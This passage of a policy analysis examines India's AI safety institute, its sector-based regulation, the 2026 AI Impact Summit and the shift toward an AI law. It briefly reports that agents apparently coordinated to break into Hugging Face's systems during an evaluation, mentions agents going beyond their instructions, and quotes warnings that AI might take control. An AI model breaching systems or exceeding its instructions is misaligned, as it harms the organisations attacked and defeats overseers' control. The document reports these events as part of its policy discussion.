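### What exists in late 2026

Official and press accounts differ on whether India has a safety institute. IndiaAI wrote in its 2025 call that the institute "has been established", and Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) also described it as established on 23 September. Eight days later, Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

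Much of the disagreement is over what "institute" means. Hindustan Times describes AI safety institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring them. India demonstrably has a mandate, a host division, a call for partners and a set of research grants. That is an institute on paper, but until somebody tests models, it does not meet the newspaper's description.

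On 7 October, the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, told a telecoms conference in Delhi that thirteen projects were in place and that the Mission intended to add more following the "formal constitution" of the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The phrase could refer to a step already taken, but more likely the step was still to come, twenty months after the minister's announcement. The number of projects had also not changed for a year.

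Neither the announcement nor the call for partners names a director or gives a staff count. The call's contact address belonged to a ministry fellow working on the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, which suggests a small team borrowed from other work. In the remarks that Business Standard reported, Shrivastava cited no model evaluation by the institute and no agreement for access to a company's systems. Either may still exist, but the government has published its exact GPU count and would probably have advertised a completed safety test.

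At the summit, Singh spoke as if the work lay ahead. He said that identifying the risks of advanced AI was not enough without the technical tools and benchmarks to measure them, and that India had no benchmarks specific to its languages. He listed Ravindran's centre, Microsoft Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD as already doing such work, but not the IndiaAI Safety Institute. He welcomed a promise AI companies made at the summit to share data on how people use their models and to work on multilingual benchmarks. Both would help Indian researchers, but neither would give them access to models for testing before release.

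The complaint had become harsher by October, when Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". His university holds two of the programme's thirteen grants. His claim is probably too sweeping. In August, AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI had launched Voice of India, a platform for testing AI systems in Indian languages, accents and dialects. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) says the platform also covers safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian legal reasoning. Vatsa may have meant a narrower kind of benchmark, one that tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or will help with crimes. Either way, the platform, which is an independent venture, supports the argument that India has the expertise.

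There is a larger gap between the dangers officials now talk about and the research they fund. Shrivastava called for proper regulation and guardrails, citing Anthropic's tightly restricted Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. According to Ravindran and Joshi, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a security evaluation, and some 700 of them worked together to get into Hugging Face's systems in around five days. Anvil might help find the kind of weaknesses such agents exploit, but a fairness toolkit or a deepfake detector would not.

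It is debatable whether India needs to study such agents itself. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". He wants binding rules where companies use AI for hiring, credit or public services, and considers independent testing more urgent than another set of principles. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured, who works in AI testing and so stands to benefit from more of it, prefers an independent regulator that could order tests and delay a release. He too stresses local conditions, including caste, religion and regional accents.

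The network of cells makes sense for those conditions because researchers can usually test a released model through the same service that customers use. But testing what an unreleased model can do to a bank or a power grid requires privileged access and specialist staff. India could reasonably rely on a foreign institute's findings for some of these tests, if that institute shares them.

### Britain's institute and the international network

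Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has nearly the opposite design. It employs its own researchers inside the government and has tested leading companies' models before release. It publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and in 2026 it released a playbook for people who build evaluations. India's institute has a broader brief, which includes training and drafting guidelines, but far fewer resources.

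The UK also coordinates the international network of such bodies, which the members founded in November 2024 and renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a year later. In December 2025 the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) gives the same list, which does not include India.

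India had not yet announced its institute when the network began, but this does not explain why it was still not a member twenty months later, and neither text gives a reason. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, the members planned to continue their discussions at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which makes India's absence odder because India was the host.

Outsiders can still read what the network publishes. Its first guidance document, completed in 2026, covers how to choose benchmarks, how to get a model to show its full ability and how to keep results comparable by recording the settings and scoring rules. Comparability is especially important for an institute made up of scattered cells, because two universities that test the same model with different settings may get different scores. The French institute has written on what to test first when money and staff are short,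 and recommends starting from the decision the result is supposed to inform. By staying outside, India gives up a say in the methods. Hindustan Times warned in October that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India will inherit their answers.

Singh backed a different group, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which Digital Futures Lab and its partners launched at the summit. Its first projects include benchmarks for multilingual AI and a classification of harms to women. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said that "the Indian AC" would sit on the steering committee. The automatic transcript garbles many names, and she almost certainly said "AISI", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute. Ravindran, who is on the new network's scientific council, pointed out that several such networks were starting at once, in Africa,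 in China and through the United Nations, and asked them to coordinate.

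## Deciding what to regulate and presenting it at the 2026 summit

The safety institute can only advise, so other bodies have to enforce any AI rules India sets. In talks and interviews between March 2025 and March 2026, Singh explained which bodies he had in mind and why he did not want a general AI law.

### The case against an early law

In March 2025, Singh spoke by video to an advertising conference in Mumbai. According to Manifest Media's *For AI in India, we don’t feel the need for stringent regulations* (2025), he described the European Union's AI Act as one of the world's most stringent frameworks. The Act puts heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. Singh said India did not favour legislation "at this stage" because it would raise costs for start-ups and researchers, and existing laws covered deepfakes and misinformation.

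By October he had added an argument about competition. He told the conference at IIT Madras that regulating now "might be giving some advantage to the big tech" and holding back Indian companies, PTI reported. A start-up with twenty engineers has to take some of them off the product to write risk assessments, which a company with thousands of employees can hire lawyers to do.

That argument supports writing a law carefully more than it supports having no law. The EU reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing. India could set a similar threshold above anything its own developers have trained, so the costs would fall on the foreign companies Singh was worried about favouring. He did not discuss that option in either talk.

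Singh wanted to regulate the uses of AI, not its development. If an application harmed people, the regulator for that sector would deal with it. He named the Indian Council of Medical Research as the regulator for health care and the Reserve Bank of India for finance. The Reserve Bank fits this role, since it licenses banks and can fine them, but the medical council is a poor example because it funds research and writes ethical guidance. A separate drug regulator licenses medical devices, including software.

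His statements also differ on when regulators should step in. In March he compared AI to road traffic, where vehicles need certificates and drivers need licences, and said regulators would evaluate tools in high-risk areas such as health care before anyone used them. In October he spoke of regulating only harm, which suggests waiting until somebody gets hurt. His March position on high-risk tools is fairly close to Europe's, with existing agencies doing the evaluations. His approach and Europe's differ most on general-purpose models, which have no single use for a sector regulator to check.

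### The risks he names

The guidelines the government later adopted describe AI as a dual-use technology, meaning the same tool can help or harm. Singh made the same point to the advertisers, saying that AI helps them create campaigns but also helps fraudsters create advertisements that trick people into sharing confidential data. He wanted companies to disclose AI-generated images and virtual influencers. As an example of bias, he said that most image models drew a right-handed person when asked for a left-handed person writing.

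ThePrint's *Future belongs to the AI-ready, entry-level software jobs will be impacted first* quotes Singh: "People with AI skills will take away jobs from people without AI skills." He expected entry-level software jobs to suffer first. That is a serious risk for India in particular, because providing IT services to the world is one of the country's core strengths, as Singh told Swissnex, and junior programmers have traditionally learned the trade by doing routine work.

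In a podcast recorded at Davos and summarised by The American Bazaar, he also said it was too risky for countries to rely completely on foreign AI as trust between governments declined. India would therefore host and govern its own models for strategic and sensitive uses.

None of these statements discusses loss of human control over AI systems or catastrophic misuse.

### The guidelines and the rules on deepfakes

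In July 2025, the ministry set up a committee headed by Balaraman Ravindran to turn this approach into policy. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the government released that November, recommended that sector regulators govern applications of AI and that India leave the underlying technology unregulated. The committee considered a separate AI law unnecessary "given the current assessment of risks".

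The committee adapted its seven principles from a report on AI in finance that the central bank had commissioned. The best known, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal. Another is that people should have final control over AI systems as far as possible, though the guidelines include this only as a general principle.

Most of the duties are voluntary at first. Companies are to publish transparency reports and give users a way to complain, and sector regulators may later make some of these measures compulsory. Liability is to depend on what a company does, how risky that is and whether the company took reasonable care. The action plan starts with an India-specific risk framework and proposals for legal amendments, followed by a working system for recording AI incidents in the medium term and new laws for "emerging risks and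 capabilities" in the long term.

The government moved faster on deepfakes. In February 2026 it amended its rules for online platforms, which must now take down AI-generated content within three hours after a court or competent authority flags it. According to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), the rules cover artificial or altered sound and images that appear real, but exempt routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. The government has also proposed a label that stays visible as long as the synthetic images are on screen, a step toward what Singh had urged the advertisers to do.

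These rules closely follow the policy of regulating harm. They apply to the platform that spreads a fake, whatever model produced it. The three hours start only once an official or a judge has noticed the fake, and by then a popular video may have reached millions of people. A label can warn viewers sooner, but a fraudster has a strong incentive to leave it off. The definition also appears to exclude text, so the rules would not help with a scam message written by a chatbot.

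### Harm that crosses sectors

Sector regulation should work reasonably well for a diagnostic tool that misreads X-rays. Doctors notice the errors, and the health authorities know the product, the maker and the hospitals that bought it.

A general-purpose model is harder to regulate. Suppose one model helps a criminal imitate a relative's voice, write convincing messages and find a flaw in a bank's software. The central bank can make the bank repair the flaw, and the police can look for the criminal, but the guidelines don't make any regulator responsible for getting the developer to change the model. If nobody has misused the model yet, there is also no complaint to investigate.

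The government can sometimes act across sectors without a new law. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reports that the government asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores after people used such software to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. Viral videos had shown electric rickshaws stopping. This remedy depends on two companies controlling the stores, so it would do little against an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and copy.

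Ravindran's committee noted that India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies and that its existing regulators have limited capacity. It proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, with an expert committee to advise it and the safety institute to provide technical help. This would make the government more likely to spot a danger that cuts across sectors. But the sector regulators keep the enforcement powers, so the group could agree that a model was dangerous and still be unable to take enforcement action against its developer.

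Ravindran gave a better defence in June 2026, when he spoke to Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India for *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026). He said the technology for building legal rules into AI systems was not ready, so India also needed self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident reports to find out what was happening in practice. He also pointed out that two countries control the most capable models, and that their governments probably largely decide who gets access. India would have to negotiate with those governments, using its large market as leverage, and should try to build such models itself.

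A law is one way for India to use its market as leverage. It could, for example, require an independent safety test before a company sells a model to Indian banks or ministries. A law that India cannot enforce against a foreign developer would achieve little, however. Incident reports are worth having with or without such a law, though they arrive only after something has gone wrong.

### From safety to impact

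Singh offered other governments India's approach as an alternative to both European regulation and the American emphasis on innovation. In Oxford Policy Pod's *From Safety to Impact* (2025), he explained why India was moving the summits beyond their early focus on safety. He wanted international rules to put responsible use ahead of restrictions on development. In his interview with Mehta, he gave the broader reason that AI must be "the great equalizer" and must not deepen inequality between countries.

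The change did not begin with him, since France had already called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit.

India grouped the agenda under the headings of people, planet and progress. Seven working groups prepared the details, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). One dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others with skills, inclusion, science, energy-efficient AI, access to resources, and economic development. More than 100 countries took part in the groups. Singh told Swissnex that preparations had begun in July 2025 and included about 600 events, about 500 of them in India. Officials used these events to consult governments, companies, academics and civil society, he said.

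Ravindran chaired the safety group, which had co-chairs from Brazil and Japan and no company members. He told Nidhi Singh that the three chairs never disagreed about the substance of their work. They had decided against telling any country what to do, and he thought almost none of the group's supporters would have backed a prescriptive text.

### What the summit produced

The main results, as Singh and Ravindran describe them, vary a good deal in how far they have got.

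| Result | Support | Force or funding |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | 92 countries, by Singh's count | Non-binding |
| Company commitments | Singh names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, TCS and Cohere | Voluntary |
| Guidance note on AI governance | 22 countries | Lists issues for national policies to address |
| Trusted AI Commons | Companies and governments welcomed the idea | Too little money for development work |
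| Global AI Impact Commons | Switzerland among the supporters | Online, with over 80 use cases from 30 countries |
| Shared computing for poorer countries | Proposed by a working group | No funding yet in March 2026 |

Singh's count of 92 includes the European Union, which is not a country. He is right that getting the United States, China and Russia to endorse the same declaration was an achievement. It was easier because the declaration is not binding, as Rai confirms in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

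Attendance is less certain. Singh claimed more than 500,000 participants, but Rai, a former head of India's national audit office, wrote four days after the summit that there had been about 300,000. Neither explains how the organisers counted, and the larger number may count people more than once if they came on several days.

The companies agreed to give more attention to developing countries and to publish data on how people use their models. Ravindran values the data because a government cannot plan for changes in employment without knowing which jobs people use AI for. He admits that the organisers kept the commitments "lightweight" and that two companies declined to sign, which Singh did not mention to Swissnex.

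The Trusted AI Commons is meant to collect tests, benchmarks and advice for countries with little data or money. A health ministry choosing a chatbot could look there for a test in a similar language before paying for its own. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea, but in June the organisers were still gathering material and had not announced the repository. Without a development budget, it can only make existing tests easier to find, and many of the tests these countries need do not exist.

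The proposal for shared computing is modelled on India's subsidised GPU scheme. India could fund that scheme from its own budget, but no government is responsible for funding one for the whole developing world. Singh hoped that the United Nations, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank would help, and that a framework would be ready for the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

Private companies promised far larger sums for India itself. Rai reports that Reliance Industries said it was ready to invest 110 billion dollars over seven years, nearly ninety times the Mission's budget. This supports Singh's description of the Mission as a catalyst, although it is only a pledge and Reliance might have invested anyway.

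### Did the summit neglect safety?

Some of the sharpest criticism came from summit attendees such as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He told Japan Today that AI systems might take control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage", and that governments were failing in their duty if they let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". A non-binding declaration and a promise of usage data do not address that criticism.

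Ravindran rejects the view that India pushed safety aside. He told Nidhi Singh that "more than 60 percent, I would say" of the events and discussions dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. In Carnegie's written summary, the 60% covers "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", which leaves out access. Ravindran was estimating, and his total could include a session on cheaper GPUs, so the figure is weak evidence of how much time the summit spent on the dangers that worry Russell.

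His argument about priorities is more persuasive. He said that in a country where AI could bring basic health care or schooling to people who have neither, it makes no sense to start the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk". An AI health adviser that misunderstands its patients is also a safety problem, and earlier summits had paid little attention to it. But his argument depends heavily on that tiny percentage, and he gave no evidence for it. Russell plainly thinks the risk is far greater. A country that depends on AI for basic services also has more to lose if the systems fail or someone turns them against it.

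Events after February made the omission look more serious. By June, Ravindran called the new models' ability to find and exploit software flaws unexpected, and alarming for anyone who was complacent. He said it was unclear whether Indian models could help with defence, "because we did not focus on this at the beginning". He expected disruption, followed by a new balance in which developers routinely use AI to check their code. For Geneva, he wanted to keep the focus on developing countries but also wanted more practical results and more money behind them.

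The summit's organisation drew separate complaints about crowds and security. Rai treats the difficulty of managing such large numbers as growing pains.

### Towards a law after March 2026

The government's position changed within months of Singh's move to the testing agency. On 3 July 2026, Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary, said the time had probably come to look at separate AI legislation. He said new rules under existing laws had dealt with the first concerns but might no longer be enough. The guidelines had rejected a law only for the time being. They had placed new laws in the long term, but Krishnan was discussing one eight months later.

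Singh based his reasoning partly on the example of the United States. According to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), he observed that the country had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now controlling access to certain frontier models, the most capable ones. He still wanted "well-calibrated" rules that would not stifle innovation.

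In September, after researchers at leading AI companies had issued public warnings, reporters asked whether India would slow down. Unnamed ministry sources said in Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) that India had no reason to pause because it was not building frontier models. That is a fair answer about Indian research, but it does not address the risk from foreign models that Indians use. The sources also said that existing duties to report cyber incidents covered AI agents that go beyond their instructions, and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines and required content of those reports.

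Vaishnaw went further on 8 October and promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month. He called safety "the most important point" and said the paper would also cover cybersecurity, deepfakes and psychological harm, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He wanted technical safeguards alongside legal rules and expected industry to take the main responsibility. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The previous December the government had told Parliament that India did not need a single law across sectors at that stage.

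The requirements of such a law are still undecided. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) recommends borrowing the EU's risk-based design while learning from its mistakes, and holding the state to the same standard as business. The last point matters in India because the government is introducing AI into public services, and someone wrongly refused a benefit cannot go to another provider.

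The consultation paper missed its deadline. On 6 December the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).
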